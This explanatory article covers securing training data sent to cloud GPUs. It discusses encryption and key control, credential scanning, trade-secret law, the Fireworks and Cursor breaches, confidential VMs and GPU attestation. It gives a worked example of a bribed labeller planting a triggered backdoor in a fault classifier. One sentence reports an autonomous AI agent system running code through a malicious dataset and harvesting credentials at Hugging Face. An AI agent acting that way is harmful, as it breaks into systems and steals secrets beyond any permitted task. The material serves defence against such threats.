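# Protecting training data sent to the cloud: encryption against theft and defences against data poisoning

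## What is sent to the cloud, who can misuse it, and what can be protected

Outsourced training means training a machine-learning model on computers that belong to someone other than the data's owner. Companies do this because a modern model needs many graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once), and renting a cluster of them for a week costs far less than buying one. The company, here called the dataset owner, has to hand over its training data, which may be the most valuable thing it has. Sharma and Chen (2020), in *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms*, reviewed ways of training on machines that the dataset owner does not trust. They start from the fact that cloud customers cannot verify that the provider leaves their data alone, so using a public cloud often means trusting the provider completely. Specialised hardware has since begun to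 change that, though not on ordinary rented machines.

The dataset owner needs to protect the data's confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality holds as long as no one without permission can read the data. A thief who copies the dataset violates it. Integrity holds as long as no one without permission can change the data, or the owner notices if they do. An attacker can violate it by adding false examples so that the model learns something harmful.

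### From the plant to the finished model

Suppose a manufacturer of cast metal parts wants a model to sort faults automatically. Cameras in its five plants have produced 100,000 images of faulty parts, at about 200 KB each, or 20 GB in all. An outside contractor's staff look at every image and label the fault as a crack, pore, scratch and so on. The labels matter commercially because the manufacturer scraps cracked parts but ships scratched ones.

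The labelled images go back to the manufacturer's own server and then over the internet to the cloud company's storage. When training starts, the rented machines copy the images from storage into main memory and then into the memory of the GPUs. Training produces a model, a file that the manufacturer downloads, installs in its plants and may later sell to customers. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) uses the standard names for the three states of the data: at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (in memory and processors during computation). Large cloud companies routinely encrypt data at rest and in transit. Data in use is harder to protect because of how training works.

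A model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a formula that combines them with an image to give an answer. Suppose an untrained model looks at a cracked part and gives "crack" a probability of 0.30 and "scratch" 0.70. The usual measure of its error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label on file: −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. For every weight, the training software works out how a tiny change would raise or lower the loss (this quantity is the gradient), and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

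new weight = old weight − step size × average gradient over a batch of images

After the step, the model might give the same image a probability of 0.31 for "crack", and the loss falls to 1.17. With batches of 100 images, one pass over the manufacturer's dataset takes 1,000 such steps, and thirty passes take 30,000. Ordinary training software needs the true pixel values repeatedly throughout the run, so decrypting the data once at the start and then re-encrypting it is not enough.

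The same arithmetic explains how a bad record affects the model. If someone has labelled the cracked part "scratch", the loss on that image is −ln 0.70, about 0.36, and the next step lowers the probability of "crack" instead of raising it. The software cannot distinguish a true label from a false one. A poisoned record is one that an attacker has inserted or changed to alter what the model learns. It takes effect through normal training, so the attacker doesn't need to break in at training time.

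### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption scrambles a file so that it looks like random noise to anyone without the right key, a secret number that reverses the process. AES, the common standard for bulk data, uses a single key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Other schemes use a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt.

A cryptographic hash reduces a file of any size to a short string, 64 characters in one common version, from which the file cannot practically be recovered. *Trade secrets and digital objects*, a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that even a slight change to the file produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes shows whether the file is still the original. But an intruder who can replace the dataset can usually replace the hash stored next to it. A digital signature guards against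 this. The manufacturer combines the hash with its private key to make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the manufacturer and has not changed since. The signature does not show whether the labels in the file are correct.

### Who can do what

In *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) considered what each party to a machine-learning project could do if it were untrustworthy. The table below does the same for the manufacturer, assuming passwords and ordinary access rules but nothing stronger. The fourth row also assumes that a partner company owns one of the five plants and the images from it, and the last row assumes that the manufacturer has added pictures from the web to its images of rarer faults.

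| Attacker | Read the data | Change the data | Change the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thief with a stolen account | Whatever the account can open | If the account may write as well as read | Only if the account can also start or edit training jobs |
| Cloud employee with administrator rights | Yes, in storage and in memory | Yes | Yes, on the machines in that person's charge |
| Cloud company | Yes, all of it | Yes, all of it | Yes, including the model it sends back |
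| Co-owner of the data | Its own share, and the rest if the partners pool readable copies | Its own share, before pooling | Not unless the partners run the training together |
| Labeller | The images assigned to that person | The labels, and the images too if the contractor returns whole files | No |
| Author of scraped web pages | No | Only the author's own pages | No |

The threat in the first row of the table has already occurred. Thieves took datasets from the AI infrastructure company Fireworks in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The threats in the lower half of the table are easier to overlook. The labeller and the web author have no access to the cloud, but they can influence the model through the records they supply, before the manufacturer has encrypted anything.

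Two other parties on Khalid and colleagues' list do not fit neatly into the table. Another customer of the same cloud may intercept traffic or interfere with the job, even when the cloud company does nothing wrong. Users of the finished model can also attack it to extract information it contains. Luqman and colleagues point out that a model can leak private information about its training data even if the owner kept that data encrypted, because the weights are computed from that data. If the manufacturer sells its model, every buyer can probe it for traces of the images.

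### Curious servers and malicious ones

The manufacturer might fear two kinds of misbehaviour by the cloud company and its staff. An honest-but-curious server does the agreed work but copies everything it can see. A malicious server also departs from the agreed work. In the example, an honest-but-curious server would copy the 20 GB of images and return a good model. A malicious one might alter labels, skip half of the 30,000 steps and bill for all of them, or tamper with the weights before sending them back.

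Most of the cryptographic methods that Sharma and Chen surveyed guarantee protection only against an honest-but-curious server. A few also account for a server that plants crafted records, or secretly reruns the algorithm on one person's data, to learn more. Even those assume that the data and the model remain intact. Many of the surveyed methods also split the work between two companies and assume that the two never share what they see. If they do, the data is no longer private.

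The milder assumption, that the provider might copy data but would not tamper with it, is somewhat reasonable for a large cloud company. Copying leaves no trace in the trained model, while sabotage may be detected and lose the company business. The assumption is much weaker for a disgruntled administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, who has the same powers but no business to lose. Protection that only guards against copying is therefore worth having, but the manufacturer may also need protection against tampering.

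Some methods in the same survey leave the labels readable to simplify the computation, on the assumption that labels reveal little. That would hurt this manufacturer in particular, because it paid the contractor for the labels, and a competitor could learn from the labels alone how often its castings crack.

### A perfectly encrypted dataset can already be poisoned

Suppose a bribed labeller marks every cracked part that has a dab of blue paint on it as "scratch". The manufacturer then hashes and signs the dataset, encrypts it with a key that nobody else has, and sends it to a cloud provider that cannot read the images. Every check passes, but the trained model has a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The model classifies cracked parts correctly unless they have blue paint on them.

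The encryption kept the images confidential throughout, but the dataset had lost its integrity before the upload began. The signature also worked, but it covers the false labels, so correcting one in transit would make the signature invalid. Conversely, a signed dataset on a public website has no confidentiality, yet nobody can alter a copy without detection.

Khalid and colleagues list encryption among the possible remedies for manipulated training data. Encryption combined with a check for changes works against an attacker who tampers with the data after it is encrypted. It does not help if the data was poisoned earlier, for example by its supplier, whom the same paper names as a possible poisoner. A newer survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), puts attempts to recover encrypted data and attempts to poison a model in different classes. But it also cites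 work in which poisoned records made it markedly easier to find out whether a given example had been in the training set, so a loss of integrity can lead to a loss of confidentiality.

### The dataset as legal property

If technical protection fails, the manufacturer's best legal claim over a dataset like this one is usually trade secrecy. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) protects information only if people in the trade do not generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law likewise requires "reasonable measures". *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) explains that protection requires no registration and has no time limit. However, an owner who did little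 to guard the information may find that it has no legal protection. In August 2025 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim over a customer list with more than 40,000 names because the owner had done too little to protect it, according to IP Update's *From confidential to careless* (2025).

Dubey notes that a compilation can qualify as a trade secret even when every item in it is public. Any customer who has received a bad part could photograph a cracked casting, but a collection of a hundred thousand such photographs, sorted by type of fault, could qualify. WIPO draws a similar line between raw data, which generally does not qualify unless it is unique or hard to obtain, and processed data, which has a better chance. The contractor's labels therefore strengthen the claim, but they also create a weak point, because WIPO adds that a third party that generates data must be bound by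 contract to keep it secret.

Trade secrecy does not prevent independent discovery, which is lawful according to EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*, so a competitor may photograph its own cracked castings and train on those images. A labelling scheme can also lose its value without leaking. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a Texas appeal over self-driving trucks. The claimant had paid people to label huge numbers of road images and said that a rival had taken its methods. In September 2026 the court upheld the refusal of a temporary injunction, partly because the rival's newer type of neural network needed far less manual labelling and had little use for the claimant's conventions. The court set no general rule about obsolete secrets.

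Copyright offers less protection. It covers a database whose selection or arrangement is original, as the European Commission's *EU copyright law* sets out, but this protection does not extend to the contents. A manufacturer that keeps an image of every faulty part has made almost no selection. Individual images may have their own copyright if they are original, but a fixed camera that fires whenever a part passes leaves little room for creative choices. The position is stronger for material that people wrote. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* covers a 2026 US appeal ruling against a legal research startup in a dispute over content from the Westlaw legal database.

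The European Union also has a database right, which protects investment rather than originality. Under *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996), anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can forbid others to extract a substantial part of them. The right lasts 15 years, according to European Commission material. The manufacturer faces two obstacles in claiming it for images from its own cameras. First, in *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that "obtaining" means seeking out and collecting existing material. Money spent on creating material does not count, and the plants create their images. Second, Article 43 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, removes the right for data from a "connected product",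 as EU Law Analysis (2024) points out, and a networked inspection camera is probably one. Databases outside the Act's scope can still qualify, as the text in DATUREX's *Recital 112* confirms, so an archive of older photographs that the manufacturer had bought and checked would stand a better chance than the output of its own cameras.

### What encryption adds to a trade-secret claim

Because the other rights are so weak, protection depends largely on the owner having taken "reasonable steps" to keep the data secret, and encryption is good evidence of them. WIPO gives the example of an industrial device that encrypts its readings as it collects them, where the owner can cite the encryption as one such step. American courts have accepted this argument. The June 2026 article *the cloud data centers and your trade secrets*, by the US law firm Sterne Kessler, cites Phreesia, a Maryland case in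 which the judge credited access limits that used encryption and passwords.

Encryption was not enough for the plaintiff in PPEX, a Wyoming case in the same article. The company protected its customer list with multifactor login and strong encryption, but it had not asked anyone to sign a confidentiality agreement, marked anything confidential or told its employees that the list was a secret. The manufacturer therefore has to give the plants and the contractor, as well as the cloud company, written notice of what they are handling. Its contracts may also need to cover data centre operators, because cloud companies often lease space in data centres that other firms run. Sterne Kessler warns that a court could treat storage with an operator the owner cannot name as disclosure to strangers.

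Encryption at rest protects stored files, but an ordinary training job needs the images in readable form. Sterne Kessler calls this encryption the one measure that the owner can guarantee "end-to-end", because it travels with the data whoever owns the building. That is fair for files that stay in storage but goes too far for training data. While the job runs, the owner's legal claim depends on the contracts. In the EU, where the test applies to whoever is lawfully in control of the information, the claim may also depend on how well the operator of the machines protects the images.

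## Encrypting the dataset for storage and transfer, and controlling the keys

The manufacturer's images will be in cloud storage much of the time, and the manufacturer can encrypt them before they leave its own server. It first removes whatever training does not need and searches the rest for passwords. It then encrypts each file, encrypts the file keys with another key that it holds outside the cloud account, and uploads the result. It logs every use of a key during training, and afterwards it withdraws access and deletes the copies.

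The thefts at Fireworks AI in October 2026 are a good test of how much this would help, because the thieves took some of the data from storage that a customer had given Fireworks access to.

### The Fireworks thefts

Fireworks runs and trains AI models for other companies. On 6 October it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, the passwords, tokens and access keys that prove identity to a computer system. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reconstructed the events from the company's bulletins. According to the first bulletin, the intruder had accessed the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, and customers had stored access keys to other services in those settings. Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data.

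On 9 November Fireworks added that, for a limited set of customers, the breach had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks also described a second intrusion. On 23 October attackers hit an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, as Greig reported, and the next day an intruder reached the machines through that company and ran an unauthorised job. A person familiar with the matter said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks has not explained how its internal credentials leaked.

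On 13 November, the coding company Cursor reported in *An update on our recent security incident* that an attacker had obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key opened a read-only bucket (a container for files in cloud storage) that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks, and the attacker copied data from it. The bucket held traces, which are records of what a coding agent did in a session. Cursor had permission to train models on these traces, most of which dated from 2025.

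A few of the traces contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and from there into archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put tampered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on the server behind Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

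The Cursor theft depended on the difference between an access key and a data key. An access key, like the one Cursor issued, is a login for a program, while a data key encrypts and decrypts the data itself.

### Removing what the training does not need

The manufacturer can limit what a thief could steal from the cloud by uploading only what training needs. A fault classifier needs the image of the casting and its label, but not the camera's serial number, the customer's order number in the file name, or the strip of factory floor visible behind the casting. If a trial on the manufacturer's own computers shows that the model works equally well at half the width and height, the manufacturer can upload the smaller images, which contain a quarter of the pixels and reveal less about the process.

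If a plant or labeller turns out to have supplied poisoned records, the manufacturer will want to know which images came from that source. Instead of deleting the names of plants and labellers, it can replace them with random codes and keep the list that matches codes to names on its own systems.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how leaving identifying labels off data considerably limited the damage from a real theft. Notion, which makes workspace software, used Fireworks to classify transcripts of its customers' chats with an AI assistant, and thieves stole some of them. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label identifying the author or workspace. The chats themselves could still contain secrets, so Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted in.

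This is why the manufacturer also needs to scan for credentials. Scanning software usually looks for known patterns, such as the fixed prefix many services use in their access keys, and for strings that look too random to be words. The second method misses a password such as "casting2024" and flags harmless hashes. Neither method finds a password on a sticky note in a photograph unless the software also extracts text from images. In a dataset of castings, credentials are more likely to be in scripts and settings files that someone left in the same folder than in the photographs.

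A scanner has to be very thorough to be of much use here. If a dataset contains 1,000 working credentials and the scanner finds 99% of them, ten remain, and an attacker may need only one. At Cursor, the traces exposed the credentials of fewer than 0.01% of customers. The manufacturer should cancel every credential the scanner finds, as well as deleting it from the dataset, because it cannot know who has already copied the file. After the theft, Cursor added secret scanning to all its code repositories and extended it to other internal data.

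### Encrypting each file

The manufacturer next encrypts each file with a method that also reveals changes, known as authenticated encryption. The usual choice is AES-GCM, a way of using the AES standard. It takes the file, a data key and a nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same key. From the key, the nonce and a counter, AES generates a keystream, a string of random-looking bits as long as the file. The software then combines the two bit by bit:

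encrypted file = file ⊕ keystream

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Applying the same keystream again restores the file. Finally, AES-GCM computes a tag, a 128-bit check value that nobody can produce without the key. The recipient's software recomputes the tag before releasing the file, and withholds the file if the result doesn't match the tag it received. The nonce and tag together take 28 bytes per image, or 2.8 MB for all 100,000.

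Without the tag, an attacker could alter the labels without being able to read them. Suppose the label file uses 0 for "crack" and 1 for "scratch". Flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted one, so an attacker who knows where a label is stored can change a crack to a scratch. Checking the tag detects this change. The tag can also cover unencrypted information, such as the file's name and version, so that the check fails if someone swaps two encrypted images. It cannot show that an entire file is missing; detecting that requires a signed list of the hashes of all the files.

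The classic mistake is to reuse a nonce with the same key, which produces the same keystream twice. For example, two uncompressed images might have pixels at the same position with brightness 200 (11001000 in binary) and 130 (10000010). If the keystream there is 01011010 both times, the encrypted bytes are 10010010 and 11011000. XORing these bytes cancels the keystream and gives 01001010, the same result as XORing the original pixels. A thief who has a copy of the first image can then work out the second. Reusing a nonce can also let an attacker forge authentication tags.

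It is easy to reuse a nonce by accident. If the five plants share a key and each uses file numbers starting from 1 as nonces, every nonce occurs up to five times. With random 96-bit nonces, the chance of any repeat among *n* files is about *n*²/2⁹⁷, or roughly 6 × 10⁻²⁰ for 100,000 images. A fresh data key for every file is safer still, because a nonce only has to be unique for its own key. A nonce can then be reused with the same key only if someone corrects a file and encrypts the new version with the old key and nonce.

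### Encrypting the keys

Encrypting each image with its own key requires 100,000 data keys of 32 bytes each, or 3.2 MB of secrets. The manufacturer encrypts each data key with one master key and stores the encrypted data key next to its file. To open a file, the training job sends the encrypted data key to a key service, which checks the job's identity, decrypts the data key with the master key and returns it. The job then uses the data key to decrypt the file. The master key never leaves the service, which usually keeps it in tamper-resistant hardware.

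With these two layers, the manufacturer can replace the master key by re-encrypting 3.2 MB instead of 20 GB. Replacing it does not help against a thief who already has the data keys. If the master key is lost, every file that depends on it becomes unreadable, so the manufacturer needs a backup of the key and its own copy of the images.

Using one key per image is also clumsy. If the training software does not keep the keys it receives, thirty passes over the data could require three million requests to the key service. Packing the images into 100 archives of 1,000, each with its own key, reduces this to 100 requests at the start of a run, but each leaked data key then exposes 1,000 images. That seems a good trade, partly because a person can read a log of 100 requests.

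### Who can decrypt

Everything now depends on who controls the master key. Cloud customers can broadly choose between three arrangements.

| Control of the master key | Who can decrypt the stored files | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed: the cloud company creates the key and applies it automatically | Anyone whom the storage account allows to read them, and the cloud company | Theft of disks from the data centre |
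| Customer-managed: the key sits in the cloud company's key service, and the owner sets the rules | Accounts with permission for both the files and the key; the cloud company still runs the service that enforces this | A thief whose stolen login covers the storage but not the key |
| Externally held: the key sits in a system that the owner runs or hires elsewhere | Only those whose requests the owner's system approves | Also the cloud company's staff, as long as the files are in storage and no job has received the data keys |

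An externally held key gives much less protection if the cloud company does the encrypting, because the company then receives readable files at upload. The manufacturer should encrypt the files on its own server and upload only the encrypted files. It should also keep the master key out of the cloud account that holds the files, since a stolen administrator login would otherwise give access to both. With an externally held key, however, a new training job cannot start while the owner's key system is down.

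Fireworks AI's *data security* lists measures including AES-256 encryption for stored data and encrypted connections for data in transit. Neither protects the data from a thief with valid access. A storage service with a provider-managed key decrypts a file for any request that passes the login check. Cursor's notice does not describe how the company encrypted its bucket, but the attacker evidently received readable traces, because they yielded working credentials.

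A customer-managed or external key might have helped, but Fireworks had to read the traces to work with them, so Cursor would have had to give it permission to decrypt them as well as access them. If the stolen access key had carried both permissions, the thief would still have received readable data. The protection works only if the permission to decrypt belongs to something the thief does not have, such as a single training machine for the few days of one job.

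### Datumaro, and when it decrypts

Datumaro, a free tool for managing image datasets, offers built-in encryption for people who do not want to build all this themselves. OpenVINO's *Encrypt Your Dataset and Train Your Model with It Directly* describes how it works, using the example of a dataset of factory errors that would expose the factory's process if it leaked. A single command converts a dataset into Datumaro's own format and encrypts it with Fernet, a ready-made scheme that uses AES for confidentiality and a check value, much like the tag in AES-GCM, for integrity.

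Datumaro writes the secret key to a text file in the same folder as the encrypted dataset, so a user who uploads the whole folder without first moving the key uploads it too. The output includes the images only if the user selects that option. Otherwise it contains only the encrypted labels, and a user who then uploads the original images separately leaves them unprotected. Datumaro also generates one key for the dataset, with no master key protecting it, so anyone who obtains that key can read everything.

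Training software must decrypt the images on the training machine, presumably as it loads them, because ordinary training needs the true pixel values. OpenVINO, the Intel toolkit that includes Datumaro, is advertised as training on the encrypted dataset "without decryption", but its training command requires the secret key. The user does avoid writing a decrypted copy of the dataset to disk first, which is a real benefit because forgotten copies are a common source of leaks. But whoever controls the rented machine can take the key from the command or the images from memory.

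### Uploading, limiting access and logging

The upload connection should be encrypted even though the files already are, because it also carries the login to the storage account.

Over-broad access is a bigger danger. The training job should be able to read only this dataset, only from the machines that run the job, and only until the job ends. Cursor's key was read-only, so the thief could not use it to plant altered traces in the bucket. But the key apparently worked from wherever the attacker was. Cursor has since tightened network restrictions across its service providers, where possible, so that stolen credentials fail outside their intended location. Restricting where a key works may be the most useful single setting for the manufacturer, because it costs almost nothing and would have made a copied key useless to anyone outside the provider's network. It would not stop an intruder already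 working from the provider's own machines.

The manufacturer should also log the time, file, account and network address of each request to the key service, and keep the log where an intruder with the cloud password cannot erase it. The log is useful only if someone has decided in advance what would look wrong. With 100 archives, a normal training run produces 100 requests at the start. Another 100 on a Sunday night could mean that someone is copying the dataset.

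Uber's experience shows why an alarm for failed logins is not enough. On 7 October an attacker used a service provider's credentials to read images of driver's licences in cloud storage that Uber had set up for that provider. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026) reports that the breach affected 149,346 people and that Uber's systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid. Uber's notice did not name the provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). If so, the theft came a day after Fireworks found the misuse and began to contain it, and two days before Uber heard about it. A customer with a good log of its own could have noticed the theft before being told. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the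 losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

The key service records only a training job's first request for a data key. Once the job has the key, it can use it any number of times without creating another log entry.

### Revoking and deleting

When the run ends, the manufacturer revokes the job's access key and its permission to use the master key, and deletes the files. Overlooked copies often survive in backups, on the local disks of training machines, or in a folder that an engineer unpacked to investigate an error. Destroying the master key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups that the manufacturer cannot reach, unless someone has saved the data keys. It does not affect unencrypted copies.

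Cursor used its bucket for historical analysis, and most of the traces in it were from the previous year. If Cursor had removed each batch once Fireworks no longer needed it, the thief would have found less, and perhaps none of the credentials.

Deleting data after a theft achieves little. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that thieves had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion cut the connection by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed that this included the dataset containing the chat transcripts. Notion reacted quickly, but Fireworks dates the intrusions to October, so the data had already been copied.

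Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to datasets, then reported such access a month later. Both statements may have been honest, since investigations take time. But a customer that waited for confirmation would have left a thief with working keys for that month. The sensible response to a first notice is therefore to cancel every credential the provider held and assume that any data it could read has leaked.

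The owner also needs its own copy of the data in case a security incident blocks access to the provider's copy. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some of its services while it tightened security. A customer whose only copy was in one of those services could not have downloaded it itself.

### Readable data in memory

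If the manufacturer does all of this correctly, a thief who copies its storage bucket or a cloud employee who browses the disks gets only 20 GB of unreadable ciphertext. But when the training job starts, the key service releases the data keys and the rented machine decrypts the images. A GPU server commonly has hundreds of gigabytes of main memory, so the entire dataset can stay there in readable form for the whole run.

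An administrator of that machine, or an intruder who gains control of it, can copy the images or the data keys without making a request to the key service. Machines that process data are also attractive targets for intruders. In July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, collected credentials and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets.

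The manufacturer can configure its key service to release data keys only after attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running. This requires purpose-built hardware, which an ordinary rented machine lacks.

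## Training inside hardware-isolated machines

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory is isolated and encrypted, so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Ordinary training software can run inside one and work on the true pixel values, while an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets only ciphertext. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a division of roles in which the cloud company runs the chip, a processor maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The manufacturer has to trust the chip maker, but no longer the cloud company's staff and software.

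### How the data keys reach the training job

Server TEEs now usually protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the cloud company's software that runs the virtual machines, can normally read all of their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are meant to prevent this, and a virtual machine with this protection is called a confidential VM. Intel's older SGX protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine.

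Suppose the manufacturer has encrypted its images as 100 archives, each with its own data key, and runs its key service outside the cloud. A training run then starts as follows:

1. The manufacturer prepares an operating system and its training software, and works out on its own computer what hash they should produce.
2. The cloud company starts the confidential VM. The processor creates a random key for it and encrypts everything that the VM writes to its private memory.
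3. The processor hashes the software as it loads. The result, called the measurement, builds up one component at a time: new measurement = hash(old measurement, next component).
4. A program inside the VM creates a public and a private key. It then asks the processor for an attestation report, which contains the measurement, the firmware versions, a hash of the public key, and a random number that the manufacturer's key service has just sent. The report carries a signature that traces back to Intel or AMD.
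5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.
6. If they match, the key service encrypts the 100 data keys with the VM's public key and sends them. Only software inside the VM can decrypt them.

The random number prevents the cloud company from replaying an old report, and the hash of the public key prevents it from passing on a genuine report with its own public key attached. If an administrator adds a line to the training software that copies images to another disk, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the data keys. Stolen credentials, which were enough in the Cursor theft, would not be enough here, because the key service releases the keys only to one particular piece of software on genuine hardware.

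### Between the processor and the GPU

The images still have to travel from the processor to the GPUs over a connection called PCIe, which crosses the server's circuit board, where someone could tap it. NVIDIA therefore built a confidential mode into its H100 GPU, part of the Hopper generation, and into the newer Blackwell generation. This mode works only with a confidential VM. NVIDIA has published little about how it works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

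At startup, the GPU's driver, which runs inside the VM, agrees on a secret with the GPU, and both derive a set of keys from it. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the software in the VM encrypts each batch of images with one of these keys and places it in a staging buffer, which is unprotected memory that both can access. The GPU fetches the batch, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The GPU sends results back the same way.

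The images are readable inside the GPU. Their protection depends on the sealed package around the GPU's memory and on a firewall that blocks requests from the rest of the server. Gu and colleagues probed about 4.2 million control addresses from outside. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what those are for.

The GPU also produces its own attestation report, which it signs with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip. The report contains hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings. The manufacturer checks the confidential VM, and software in the VM compares these hashes with reference values from NVIDIA before the VM sends the GPU any images.

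Gu and colleagues also found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves information about their order readable in the staging buffer. The cloud company could follow the activity there and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones. These leaks reveal the timing of a training run and perhaps the size of some transfers, which is a small loss for the manufacturer. A larger uncertainty is how NVIDIA's software protects datasets when it moves them, which the researchers could only infer because the software is closed.

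Training on several GPUs can also expose data as it moves between them. Each GPU usually computes gradients from part of the batch and exchanges them with the others over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Gradients depend on the images, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from them. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, the confidential mode that supports several GPUs encrypts PCIe but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Blackwell can encrypt both. A manufacturer that rents eight H100s in "confidential" mode may therefore be sending its gradients unencrypted.

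### What the protection costs

Published measurements for training on several GPUs range from an 11% slowdown to a slowdown by a factor of more than 40. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) added their own GPU encryption software to ordinary training because NVIDIA had not yet released suitable drivers for several GPUs.

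| Measurement | Training job | Time per step, relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Language model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Same model, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Mixture-of-experts model (only part of it works on each input), about 43 billion weights | 1.11 |
| Lee and colleagues, two GPUs, emulated | ResNet-50, an image classifier | 1.97 |
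| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs, emulated | ResNet-50 | 3.29 |
| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs, emulated | GPT-2-XL, a language model | 41.6, or 3.03 after tuning |

Lee and colleagues explain why their figures rise so steeply. With *n* GPUs and *k* exchanges of gradients per training step, the encryption and checking work grows as

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

Training ResNet-50 takes five exchanges per step, so four GPUs need 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 such operations. GPT-2-XL takes 142 exchanges per step, which requires 1,704 operations. Sending gradients in fewer, larger packets reduced the slowdown from 41.6 to 3.03.

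Asad and Grunseid measured NVIDIA's own encryption on real hardware, so their figures are the better guide to a current machine. They found that encrypting NVLink reduced its bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18% and that the GPUs calculated as fast as before. At a 13% overhead, a ten-hour job takes about 11 hours and 20 minutes. The older figures still show that how a training job splits its communication can matter more than the choice of encryption.

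A fault classifier may well fit on a single GPU, which avoids the NVLink overhead. Asad and Grunseid tested single GPUs only on inference, which means running a finished model. The overhead was under 1% with modified software, but 34 to 39% with a standard package that had to wait for each result to cross the encrypted connection. Lee and colleagues' two-GPU test allows a rough estimate for training on one GPU. Their protected ResNet-50 step took 1.97 times as long as normal, and encrypting the image batches took 8.6% of that time, or about 17% of an unprotected step. Their encryption ran at less than half the speed that NVIDIA claims for its own encryption, so the true overhead is probably lower.

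Even that may be too pessimistic for the manufacturer. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large encrypted transfers to the GPU. At that rate, transferring the 20 GB of images takes two seconds, or one minute for thirty passes, although software that decompresses the images before sending them has to transfer more data.

A job that spans several servers is harder to protect. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network card, so gradients must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. The manufacturer can avoid the problem by renting a single server, which is enough for a dataset of this size.

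### Citadel++: when nobody may read the training code

Attestation proves which software is running, and that is enough if the manufacturer wrote the software or has read it. But a consultant might supply the model and refuse to show anyone the training code, while the partner company that owns one of the five plants might refuse to show the manufacturer its images. A TEE would then prevent everyone from seeing what the code does, even if the code steals the images.

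*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes Citadel++, a system built for this situation. Each party encrypts what it owns and uploads it to ordinary cloud storage. It then attests a key service, which runs in a TEE, and gives it the keys and the agreed settings for the training session. The key service attests every other component before releasing any keys to them. Afterwards it discards its copies of the keys, so the consultant cannot start a second session on the same images without asking their owners.

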